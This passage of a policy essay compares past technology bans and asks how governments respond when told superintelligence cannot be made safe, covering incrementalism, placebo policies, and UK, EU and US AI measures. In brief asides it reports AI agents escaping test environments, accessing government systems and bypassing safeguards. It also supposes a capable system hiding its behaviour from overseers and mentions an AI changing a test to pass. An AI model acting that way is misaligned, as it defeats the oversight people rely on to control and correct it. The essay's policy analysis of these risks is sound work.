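The convention does allow a different technical fix. A weapon is exempt if it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy and deactivate itself. Officials can check most of this by examining the design, whereas measuring a failure rate requires firing thousands of bomblets.

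In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports 124 member countries and a rise in civilian casualties. The United States, Russia, Ukraine and Israel are not members.

### Blinding lasers, banned before armies had them

In October 1995, governments at the CCW conference in Vienna banned blinding lasers but failed to agree on mines. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute, delegates completed only one of the conference's two main tasks, the laser protocol. The same delegates negotiated both issues under a consensus rule, so the rule alone can't explain why only one effort succeeded.

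Protective goggles or medical treatment might have made a ban on blinding laser weapons unnecessary, but experts whom the ICRC consulted between 1989 and 1991 saw little promise in either. Goggles block only the wavelengths they are designed for, so an enemy could choose another, and no surgeon can restore a burned retina.

Blinding lasers differed from mines mainly in that armies had little to give up. In September 1995, *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that no country was mass-producing them, although at least eight were researching them. Human Rights Watch argued that the weapons would spread quickly to governments and armed groups unless the conference acted.

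The United States opposed a ban until shortly before the conference. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes Matheson as saying in January 1995 that the difficulties a ban would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Nine months later, the United States accepted a text that met this concern.

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but it does not ban developing them. Armies may still aim other lasers at cameras and gunsights, even if this sometimes blinds the person behind them.

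*New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) calls the ban on blinding lasers the first in more than 100 years on a specific weapon before its wide deployment. There have been no confirmed reports since then of any army using these weapons on a large scale. This is a good record, but armies kept the military lasers they most wanted, so it is weak evidence that a ban could hold when armies must give up something they value.

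### Mining in Antarctica

Governments also banned mining in Antarctica before anyone had tried it. They first tried to regulate it. The convention they adopted in June 1988 prohibited mining until members judged that the technology for safe operations existed and that operators could monitor the environment and respond effectively to accidents.

The convention never took effect. Every country with a territorial claim in Antarctica had to ratify it, and in 1989 two of them, Australia and France, declined and proposed a ban instead. Two accidents that year helped their case. In January an Argentine supply ship ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked several hundred thousand liters of fuel. In March the *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska.

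Neither ship was involved in mining, and nobody had shown that safe mining in Antarctica was impossible. Opponents doubted that the proposed safeguards would be enough in a place so remote and slow to recover, or that regulators would refuse permission once companies had invested. Supporters of the 1988 convention replied that its conditions were so strict that it might amount to a ban anyway.

In October 1991 governments signed the Madrid Protocol, which forbids all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. It has been in force since 1998. From 2048, any country with a vote on Antarctic matters can call a conference to review it, but governments can't lift the ban unless binding rules on mining are in force. The United States insisted on a way out, so a country can leave the protocol if an amendment agreed at such a conference fails to take effect within three years.

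Nobody has mined there since, though Russian geological surveys have raised some suspicion. The ban has not been seriously tested, because no company has found a deposit worth the cost of extracting it from under the ice.

### Why the nuclear states did not follow

In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. In the summary of the first, in Oslo, the chair concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the victims, and that it might be impossible to build the capacity to do so. This argument concerns rescue and medical care rather than making the weapon itself safe, but it follows the same reasoning that prevention is the only remedy if nobody can deal with the consequences.

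In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and it came into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports that nuclear-armed states have kept resisting disarmament commitments and increased spending on their arsenals.

Nuclear-armed governments generally accept that a nuclear war would be catastrophic. They argue that this makes deterrence work, because no enemy will start a war that nobody can recover from. So the claim that nothing can be done for the victims persuaded governments without nuclear weapons to ban them, but gave nuclear-armed governments another reason to keep theirs. People who agree that a danger has no remedy can still support opposite policies if they disagree about how to prevent it.

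### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, because these defenses work partly by recognizing molecular shapes. Viruses that normally attack bacteria would probably not infect them either.

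The scientists considered technical fixes such as making mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature, or developing drugs against them in advance. They judged both inadequate, because somebody could remove the dependence by accident or on purpose, and no one could treat whole ecosystems with drugs. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that these would not be dangerous, and that funders not support such work.

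Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves, which makes their warning more credible. Their evidence is still indirect because nobody has built a mirror cell, and they thought the technology was at least ten years away. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium, a quick response to a warning about something that doesn't exist yet. But neither recommendation is binding, and there was no binding international ban by the end of that year.

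The scientists did not ask for a halt to all research on mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Chemists can make these molecules without a living mirror cell, so following the recommendation would preserve most of the likely benefits.

### Autonomous weapons in November 2026

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Supporters argue for a technical fix in which better sensors and testing could make these weapons more accurate than frightened soldiers. Opponents reply that greater accuracy doesn't settle who is responsible when a machine kills the wrong person, and many object to a machine making the decision at all. Nobody has produced evidence on autonomous weapons as clear as the dud counts from Lebanon were on cluster munitions.

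The 128 members of the CCW met in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the conference, 98 governments supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a *Guardian* report, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

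Russia maintained its objections through an all-night session. Early on November 21, the members agreed instead that a group of experts would continue working on a text of rules until 2028, without deciding whether the rules would be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that the members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

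The outcome resembles that of the mine talks in May 1996, when a conference that required consensus produced less than many governments wanted. Governments that want more could again negotiate a treaty among themselves. But several armies now consider autonomous drones essential, so a treaty that their countries don't join might have less effect than the mine ban did.

### Human cloning and the ozone layer

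Agreement that a technology is unsafe and wrong may not lead to a ban. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and many cloned animals have died young or had serious defects. Nobody knew how to clone a baby safely, and almost no government wanted anyone to try. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against human reproductive cloning.

A binding UN ban on reproductive cloning failed because its supporters couldn't agree on how much to forbid. The United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, which countries such as Britain permitted. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the subject. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning in their own laws.

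The ozone treaty is contrary evidence of another kind. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody could make CFCs harmless to ozone, so there was no technical fix in the narrow sense, but chemical companies could make substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and in 1990, as substitutes became available, governments agreed to phase them out completely. Perhaps people accept a ban most easily when a substitute can do what the banned product did. That would fit Kingdon's view that a solution comes first better than the idea that hopelessness leads to prohibition.

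### Comparing the cases

The table's ratings of value and stigma are rough judgements. Stigma means that many people consider using the technology shameful, whether or not it is legal.

| Technology and result | Military or commercial value | Substitutes | Verification | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines: banned in 1997, some withdrawals | Moderate, disputed | Sensors, patrols, anti-vehicle mines | Members' own reports, possible fact-finding missions | Strong |
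| Cluster munitions: banned in 2008, one withdrawal | High for some armies | Single-warhead and guided weapons | Members' own reports | Strong |
| Blinding lasers: banned in 1995 | Low | Lasers aimed at equipment | None | Strong |
| Antarctic mining: banned in 1991 | Unproven | Mines elsewhere | Easy, since mines are visible and members can inspect | Moderate |
| Nuclear weapons: banned in 2017 without the states that have them | Very high for those states | None they accept | Possible but intrusive | Strong, but not enough to make owners disarm |
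| Mirror bacteria: voluntary restraint | Speculative | Mirror molecules made chemically | Hard, since a small laboratory might be enough | Growing among scientists |
| Autonomous weapons: rules in preparation | High and rising | Remotely controlled weapons | Very hard, since the difference may be only software | Moderate |
| Cloned babies: no binding UN ban | Low | Other fertility treatment | Hard | Very strong |
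| CFCs: phased out from 1987 | High | Good ones by the 1990s | Trade records and air samples | Moderate |

The most consistent feature of the bans that have held is that the banned technology had little value to the countries that joined. Where it was valuable, as with CFCs, countries could use a substitute. Some countries left the mine ban treaty when mines seemed more valuable after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although the danger to civilians had not changed.

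Not all of these bans had strong verification. The protocol on blinding lasers has none, and the ICRC urged governments not to let disputes about inspection delay the mine ban, noting that countries had largely respected earlier weapons bans without inspection. Most of these bans were useful even if some countries cheated or stayed out. For example, each country that gives up mines leaves fewer to clear. By contrast, a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one developer evaded it.

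Bans were also easier to reach when it was clear what they would cover. People can recognize an anti-personnel mine or a drilling site fairly easily, but they can't easily tell whether a bomblet will fail less than 1% of the time. The cloning talks broke down over what to prohibit, and that is also hard to define for autonomous weapons. A campaigner who shows that a fix is unreliable can therefore argue for a ban both because the fix doesn't protect people and because a rule that depends on it is hard to enforce.

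Stigma seems to help bring about a ban, but it isn't sufficient. Stigma was stronger for cloning than for Antarctic mining, yet only mining got a binding international ban. Stigma also doesn't require many victims. Blinding lasers had injured very few people when states agreed to ban them in 1995, but the injury was easy for anyone to imagine.

Governments in these cases acted on evidence or a judgement that the available technical fix was inadequate, without waiting for proof that a fix was impossible. For mines and cluster munitions, this mattered mainly because it discredited the compromise of regulating weapons that didn't self-destruct and keeping those that did. Once many officials stopped believing that self-destructing weapons solved the problem, the remaining choice was between a ban and accepting the harm. Many governments whose armies relied on the weapons accepted the harm.

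### Bans that people have forgotten

This set of cases makes prohibition look easier than it is, because successful bans are commemorated and so are better known than failed attempts. In 1899 governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. They renewed it in 1907, but several major powers did not sign, and aircraft bombed cities in the First World War. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but the other powers refused.

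Many other technologies can't be made safe, yet few governments have tried to ban them. Cigarette companies sold filters and "light" brands for decades as a kind of technical fix. Researchers eventually found that smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply and gained little or nothing, but most governments still didn't ban cigarettes. Bhutan banned their sale in 2004 but lifted the ban in 2021.

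A set of famous cases has the same flaw as the agenda studies that looked only at successes, so it can't show how likely a ban is when safety fixes fail. A full list of technologies whose safety fixes had failed would include cigarettes, motorcycles and alcohol as well as mines, and probably only a small minority of them would have been banned. Bans would be more likely for weapons that few armies wanted, and less likely for products that millions of people used every day.

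## What do governments do when they can neither solve nor ban?

Most governments restrict cigarettes without banning them, and they respond similarly to many other dangers they can neither remove nor prohibit. Officials take small steps and see what happens, or pay researchers to look for a remedy. Sometimes they do something that mainly shows concern.

### Muddling through

The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). One of his examples was an official setting policy on inflation. The textbook method would require her to list every value at stake, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. She would then list every possible policy and work out its effect on each value. Lindblom thought nobody has the time or knowledge to do this for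 a complicated problem.

In practice, he wrote, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, a method political scientists call incrementalism. An official works out her values while comparing actual policies, not beforehand. For example, she finds out how much unemployment she would accept for lower prices by choosing between two policies. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through* describes goals and analysis in this method as "closely intertwined". She adopts one policy, expects to be partly wrong, and corrects it when the results come in. Because the new policy resembles the old one, she can use past experience to predict its effects, and she can usually reverse it.

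Lindblom also noticed that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. A legislator who thinks alignment is impossible and one who thinks researchers need five more years can both vote to make companies report accidents. A government that muddles through therefore doesn't have to decide whether the problem has a solution, so a claim that it has none is less of an obstacle than Kingdon's theory suggests.

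In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom answered critics who thought his method too timid by arguing that small steps can add up quickly if a government takes them often. A tobacco tax that rises by 5% a year is 63% higher after ten years, a larger increase than if the government had argued for a decade and then raised the tax by 40%.

According to *Incrementalism: Dead Yet Flourishing*, Lindblom's criticism of the textbook method has held up well, but his alternative has almost disappeared as a complete strategy. Its main rules of thumb, though, are widely used in many applied fields.

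### Wicked problems and small wins

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, were less confident about small steps. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they contrasted "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, with "wicked" ones, such as street crime. A chess player knows when she has found checkmate, but nobody can say when a city has finished dealing with crime. People who blame crime on poverty also want a different remedy from those who blame a shortage of police.

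Rittel and Webber thought governments re-solve wicked problems over and over, much as they do the chronic problems Peters described, so a wicked problem isn't necessarily hopeless. Parts of alignment look tame by Rittel and Webber's standard, since a programmer can tell whether an AI system fixed the bug or changed the test, but the question of whose values a powerful system should follow looks wicked. A campaigner who calls alignment wicked is therefore making a much weaker claim than one who calls it impossible, and officials can keep working on a wicked problem.

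Rittel and Webber warned that a small improvement can make a larger one harder. In their example, an office saves money by computerizing its procedures, but reorganizing it later costs more because the computers are set up for the old arrangement. AI companies could have a similar effect by training chatbots to be reliably polite. People might come to depend on the systems more, while the companies still could not control a much more capable one.

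*Small Wins* (Weick, 1984) argues that the way people define a problem can stop them from acting on it. Calling a problem serious raises arousal, roughly how worked up people are. This helps if they already know what to do, but if they have to work out something new, high arousal narrows their attention and sends them back to old habits. Weick therefore recommended describing large problems as a series of smaller ones and aiming for small wins, each "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance".

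One of Weick's cases was the US Environmental Protection Agency, which opened in 1970 with a mandate to clean up the whole environment. Its first head, William Ruckelshaus, found an obscure 80-year-old law that let him act against cities for polluting water. He announced five lawsuits against major cities on the agency's first day. Air pollution was more visible, but he could get a quick result on water, which gave the agency a reputation to build on. Weick stressed that small wins seldom follow a plan, because each one changes who the allies and opponents are.

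Weick's evidence consists mostly of successes, and some of it is odd. He cited the Pittsburgh Steelers, a football team that had won 59 of 60 games against teams with losing records but only 29 of 55 against teams with winning ones. Any good team will do better against weak opponents. The experiments on fear reviewed by Tannenbaum and colleagues also don't show performance falling at high levels of fear, though most of them tested whether people followed simple advice, and Weick's claim is about difficult tasks.

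If Weick is right, a warning about superintelligence could hold legislators' attention but make them think less clearly. Alarmed, they might choose familiar measures that don't fit the problem. A smaller proposal, such as a duty to report any AI system that escapes its test environment, would be easier to think through and enact.

### Policies that work only above a threshold

Some policies are useless in small amounts. *Nonincremental Policy Making* (Schulman, 1975) describes policies that a government can't divide into portions, using crewed space exploration as the case. A rocket that goes halfway to the moon doesn't deliver half the benefit. In a later book, Schulman argued that many policies fail because the money and organization behind them don't match the scale of the goal.

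A halt to superintelligence may be one of these, because a halt that binds only some developers leaves the others free to build a superintelligence that no one can control.

| Developers bound by the halt | Chance that somebody builds it |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One | 88% |
| Two | 75% |
| Three | 50% |
| All four | 0% |

The first developer to stop reduces the risk by about 6 percentage points and the last reduces it by 50, so a government that judged the policy after the first one stopped would probably give up. Real developers aren't independent, since they copy one another, and halting the leading company would gain more time than halting the slowest. But the example shows why early results from a partial halt could mislead a government.

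Reporting duties can help even if few developers comply, because each developer that reports its accidents adds to what regulators know. Incrementalism in AI policy therefore best suits measures that gather information.

### When there is no second try

Trial and error works only if the mistakes are survivable. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) explains why the method seems unsuited to dangerous technologies. A mistake may affect the whole world, it may be irreversible, and its effects may take decades to appear. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to accumulate. There may also be too many possible dangers to watch. More than 60,000 chemicals were in commercial use in the United States at the time.

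They found that people had learned a good deal from small failures, though they had expected to find that regulators had done the job badly. Beekeepers complained soon after farmers began spraying inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists put a net over a tree and its bees, sprayed as usual, and found that many of the bees died. By the 1890s, agricultural experts were telling farmers to wait until trees had finished blossoming. Later complaints about arsenic on fruit led to limits on residues. By the 1980s, Americans' expected daily intake of the insecticide malathion was under 1% of the official limit.

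Incrementalists reply to the problem of irreversible harm that regulators can learn from lesser incidents before a catastrophe happens. The strength of this reply depends on how common lesser incidents are relative to catastrophes. Suppose regulators need ten lesser incidents to learn how to prevent a catastrophe. If 1 incident in 100 is catastrophic, they have about a 90% chance of seeing ten lesser ones first. If 1 in 10 is catastrophic, the chance is about 35%.

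Morone and Woodhouse wanted governments to limit the possible damage in advance, err on the side of caution, and test for dangers instead of waiting for accidents to reveal them. The closest match among their cases was genetic engineering. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that spliced DNA from one organism into another. Two years later, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited the riskiest experiments in the research it funded and required secure laboratories or weakened bacteria for others.

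Government scientists then tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH had started with strict limits, and in the late 1970s it began to loosen them in steps. When a mistake could be irreversible, this is safer than starting with loose limits and tightening them later.

The study drew its cases from a country that had not had a catastrophe, a bias it partly acknowledges by noting that the ecosystem had been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably expect. The chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984, and the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986. A study that began with those two disasters would have reached a less optimistic conclusion about learning from error.

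AI is causing less serious incidents. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists AI agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents are useful feedback if a superintelligence would fail for the same reasons, but much less useful if a more capable system could hide its behavior until nobody could stop it. Regulators also have less time than they had with DDT, since developers release new models every few months.

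*Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses a dilemma described by the historian of science David Collingridge. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to control it well, and by the time people do, the technology has become hard to change. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) adds that industries use the delay to gain political power. It proposes temporary moratoria during which regulators run experiments on the risks, roughly as biologists and the NIH did in the 1970s. This keeps regulation politically possible until regulators know enough to decide.

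### Paying for a search

Governments also pay for research on problems that nobody can yet solve. In 1970, the US House of Representatives passed a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's budget rose from about $230 million that year to about $760 million in 1976.

Nobody had conquered cancer by 1976. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991, then fell by about a third by 2022. About half of people diagnosed in the mid-1970s lived at least five years, compared with nearly 70% of those diagnosed in the late 2010s, though earlier diagnosis accounts for part of that gain. The search for a cure helped, but much of the fall in deaths came from people smoking less, helped by policies that did not depend on a cure.

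The Alzheimer's program followed the same pattern. Congress passed the National Alzheimer's Project Act at the end of 2010, and the national plan of May 2012 set a goal of preventing and effectively treating the disease by 2025. NIH spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from about $450 million in 2011 to about $3.8 billion in 2024.

By 2025 doctors had two new drugs that modestly slow Alzheimer's disease. In the main trial of one, lecanemab, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, compared with 1.66 points for those on a placebo. Some patients on the drug had swelling or bleeding in the brain. Nobody could yet prevent or cure the disease, but Congress had already extended the program to 2035.

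So legislators will spend large sums on a problem that has no technical fix, and will continue after missing the deadline. But both campaigns promised a cure by a set date, and nobody was telling Congress that a cure was impossible. These programs fit the suggestion that officials will act as long as they believe a solution is within reach.

If alignment research fails while companies keep building more capable AI systems, the danger grows, whereas failed research on a disease such as cancer leaves patients no worse off than before.

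### Placebo policies

Tenbensel observes in *Placebo policies won't fix crises* (2022) that governments under strong pressure to act, but with little capacity to do so, often adopt measures that make people feel better and do little else. The political scientist Allan McConnell calls this position a policy trap, meaning that people expect more of a government than it can deliver. A placebo policy doesn't address the deeper causes, but it shows that the government has something in place, and McConnell thinks it is often the least risky way out.

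His case is Keith Hellawell, a former chief constable whom Tony Blair's government appointed as Britain's "Drugs Tsar" in 1998. Hellawell was to coordinate departments that he did not control. The government's ten-year strategy came to include a target of halving young people's use of heroin and cocaine by 2008. After the 2001 election, ministers moved Hellawell to a part-time role. He resigned in 2002, and the government dropped the target later that year.

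On McConnell's account, campaigners create a policy trap if they persuade the public that superintelligence is dangerous and persuade ministers that nobody can align it, but ministers don't believe a ban would work. The account predicts that ministers would then appoint somebody, announce a strategy and hope that attention moves on, rather than neglect the problem or ban the technology.

A placebo policy can be better than nothing. An adviser with no power can still publish awkward facts, and critics can hold a government to a target it has announced. The harm comes when people believe the policy is working and stop asking for anything else.

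### AI measures short of a ban

Some legislators have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but most measures on advanced AI that governments have adopted, or that politicians and companies have proposed, are milder and vary in what they do.

The UK's Alignment Project funds the search for a solution. The government's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million from public, private and charitable funders. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million and was supporting about 60 research projects. The NIH spends £27 million on dementia in about three and a half days. This comparison understates the total effort because AI companies also pay for alignment research, but it is a fair measure of the priority governments give the subject.

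Some governments use testing and reporting laws to gather information. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. European Union law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for severe risks. It also lets the European Commission ask for a model's withdrawal, a power that California's law does not include.

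In Britain, two parliamentary committees have asked the government to do more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single independent statutory body with power to penalise wrongdoing, prior approval for high-risk systems, and a ban on some uses, possibly including subliminal techniques. It notes that developers deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power. The committee was mainly concerned with people's rights when others use AI to make decisions about them.

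The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to addressing the dangers of advanced AI. It opened its inquiry in October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Its November report lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a power to stop. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible release. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back.

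In the United States, Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

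| Measure | Main type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | Search | Development continues at the same pace |
| California's reporting law | Information | Nobody gains a power to stop a model |
| EU law on general-purpose models | Information, with some power to act | How readily officials would use the power |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights' regulator | Control of risky uses | The government has not adopted it |
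| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's proposals | Information and control of development | The government has not adopted them |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Limited control | Whether a court could act in time |

The word "imminent" matters in Anthropic's bill because evidence strong enough to show that an irreversible harm is imminent may arrive too late to prevent it. Courts can usually wait for strong evidence because they can order a remedy after the harm occurs, but an irreversible harm can't be undone.

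### Telling a first step from a placebo

A measure is a placebo if, even working exactly as planned, it would neither reduce the danger nor provide information that someone needs for the next decision. This test is more useful than judging motives, because a sincere minister can adopt a useless measure and a cynical one can adopt a measure that helps. Incident reports are not placebos by this test, provided an official with the power to act reads them.

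A government that is really muddling through should also be able to say in advance what result would make it change its policy. For the Alignment Project, ministers could name the progress they expect by 2028 and the restriction they would consider if they don't see it. Britain's drug strategy shows that a target alone isn't enough, because the government that set it could drop it. A statutory review by an independent body is harder to drop.

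Finally, a limited measure can make stronger ones easier or harder to adopt later. In 1955, the US Congress passed an air pollution law that did little more than pay for research. That research produced evidence and specialists, and by 1970 Congress had given the federal government power to set national limits. By contrast, the 1965 law on cigarette labels put a mild warning on packets but blocked a stronger measure by barring regulators, until 1969, from requiring warnings in advertisements.

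By this standard, the parts of Anthropic's bill that override state laws deserve as much attention as its safety rules. A weak federal law can be a first step if it leaves California free to go further, but it could become the limit on regulation if it blocks stricter state laws and Congress then loses interest.

The British government's answer to the November report will be another case to judge. Governments usually reply to committees within two months. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A minister could write that whether he was preparing a bill or hoping to avoid one. A reply that names a body, its powers and a date for legislation would be a first step, while an undated promise to keep reviewing the matter would look more like a placebo.

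## How do lawmakers respond when told superintelligence cannot be made safe?

The MPs who wrote the November report had spent weeks hearing evidence about advanced AI, but many lawmakers first learn about superintelligence in a short meeting with someone who wants their support. What they hear depends on whom they meet, because people who agree that superintelligence would be dangerous still disagree about whether anyone can align it, and they ask governments for different things.

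### "Impossible in principle"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks nobody will ever fully control a superintelligence. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it. Nobody has done this for controlling superintelligence, so in his view researchers have assumed that control is possible when they ought to prove it.

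He also collects arguments that control is impossible. One is a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict everything it will do.

Safety may not require predicting exactly what a superintelligence will do. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Similarly, the developer of an aligned superintelligence might not know how it would cure a disease but still have good reason to think it wouldn't harm the patients. Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict such a system better than chance, but he thinks "there is no such thing as partial safety" when the possible harm is extinction.

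Another argument, which he takes from Alfonseca and colleagues, builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If a checker could tell whether any program will harm people, someone could take a program, add a harmful act that happens only once the program stops, and run the checker on the result. The answer would show whether the original program stops, so a checker that works in every case can't exist.

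As Yampolskiy notes, this result applies only to methods that must work on any program. Developers need to check just the program they build, and they could try to make it easy to check.

Yampolskiy asked governments in a 2026 interview, Into the Impossible's *Roman Yampolskiy*, to pause development of the most advanced models until someone solves control. If he is right that nobody can, he said, the pause "becomes a permanent ban". A legislator could vote for that pause without accepting any of his proofs. In another interview that year, The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*, he favored a permanent ban from the start, with narrow AI tools for specific tasks instead of a general superintelligence.

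Some people who believe superintelligence cannot be made safe also see little point in funding a search for a way to do it. The *Scientific American* opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, which draws on Yampolskiy's work, argues that safety research will not make general AI safe. But most people who want a halt would like that research to continue.

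### "Not in time"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, also wants a halt, but its leaders don't claim to have a proof that superintelligence can't be made safe. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky says he has always used "impossible" to mean that he couldn't see a way to do something. He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time.

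MIRI has changed direction before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its director, wrote that a research push the institute began in 2017 had largely failed.

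*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by the institute's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gives two reasons why MIRI was then putting policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had grown less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken their warnings more seriously than the leaders had expected. At a US Senate forum in late 2023, for example, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

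MIRI wants an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI "for a very long time" (*April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). Bourgon says never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy, so MIRI is not asking for a permanent ban. If governments won't agree to a halt yet, MIRI would like them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

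Bourgon thought even this policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan MIRI knew of. People can evidently be pessimistic about both the technology and the politics and keep working. But MIRI's staff had already devoted their careers to the problem, and a minister with many other problems could more easily move on.

In a dissent attached to the update, one MIRI staff member expected persuading AI companies and researchers to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years, and wanted the institute to work on the science behind safety standards. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

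### "Hard, but worth working on"

Others think alignment is difficult but solvable, and ask governments for research money, testing and safety standards. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in December 2022 that people only need to align a system good enough to help them work out how to align a superintelligence. He also argued that it is usually easier to judge a solution than to find one. Critics reply that people may not be able to judge the work of a system that understands the subject better than they do.

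Research can also help settle whether a ban is necessary. In 2023 Anthropic published a plan that allowed for alignment being easy, hard or impossible. If it looked impossible, the company said, its role would be to provide the evidence and raise the alarm so that others could prevent dangerous systems from being built. This would be difficult for a company that sells AI, because it would have to announce that its most ambitious product should not exist.

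These groups also disagree about tactics. One commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considered it an open question whether campaigners achieve more by supporting the UK's AI Security Institute and better testing or by demanding an immediate moratorium. The little evidence available on this includes accounts of meetings between campaigners and lawmakers.

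### Congressional staff in 2023

In May and June 2023, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who writes as Akash held about 50 to 70 meetings on AI risk with staff of members of the US Congress. Akash describes the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an interview by hath.

Most staff were open-minded and wanted to learn, though Akash had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Many seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it and were glad that somebody else was. In about a tenth of offices, staff said that their member was thinking of introducing a bill or helping to lead someone else's. Akash counted only about four people who cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help with legislation.

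Many of the staff asked Akash for draft legislation. Akash had ideas for a licensing system but no bill, and later regretted not bringing one. A commenter on the post, who had tried similar work in Washington, wrote that staff get annoyed when people bring them an unfamiliar problem and expect them to think of the solution.

This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts. People were willing to discuss the problem, but few acted on it without a proposal. But a bill might not have changed much, because Congress passes few bills on any subject. Akash also said little about superintelligence or loss of control, which were part of a longer list of dangers, so these meetings can't show how staff react to hearing that a danger has no technical fix.

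### British parliamentarians from 2024 to 2026

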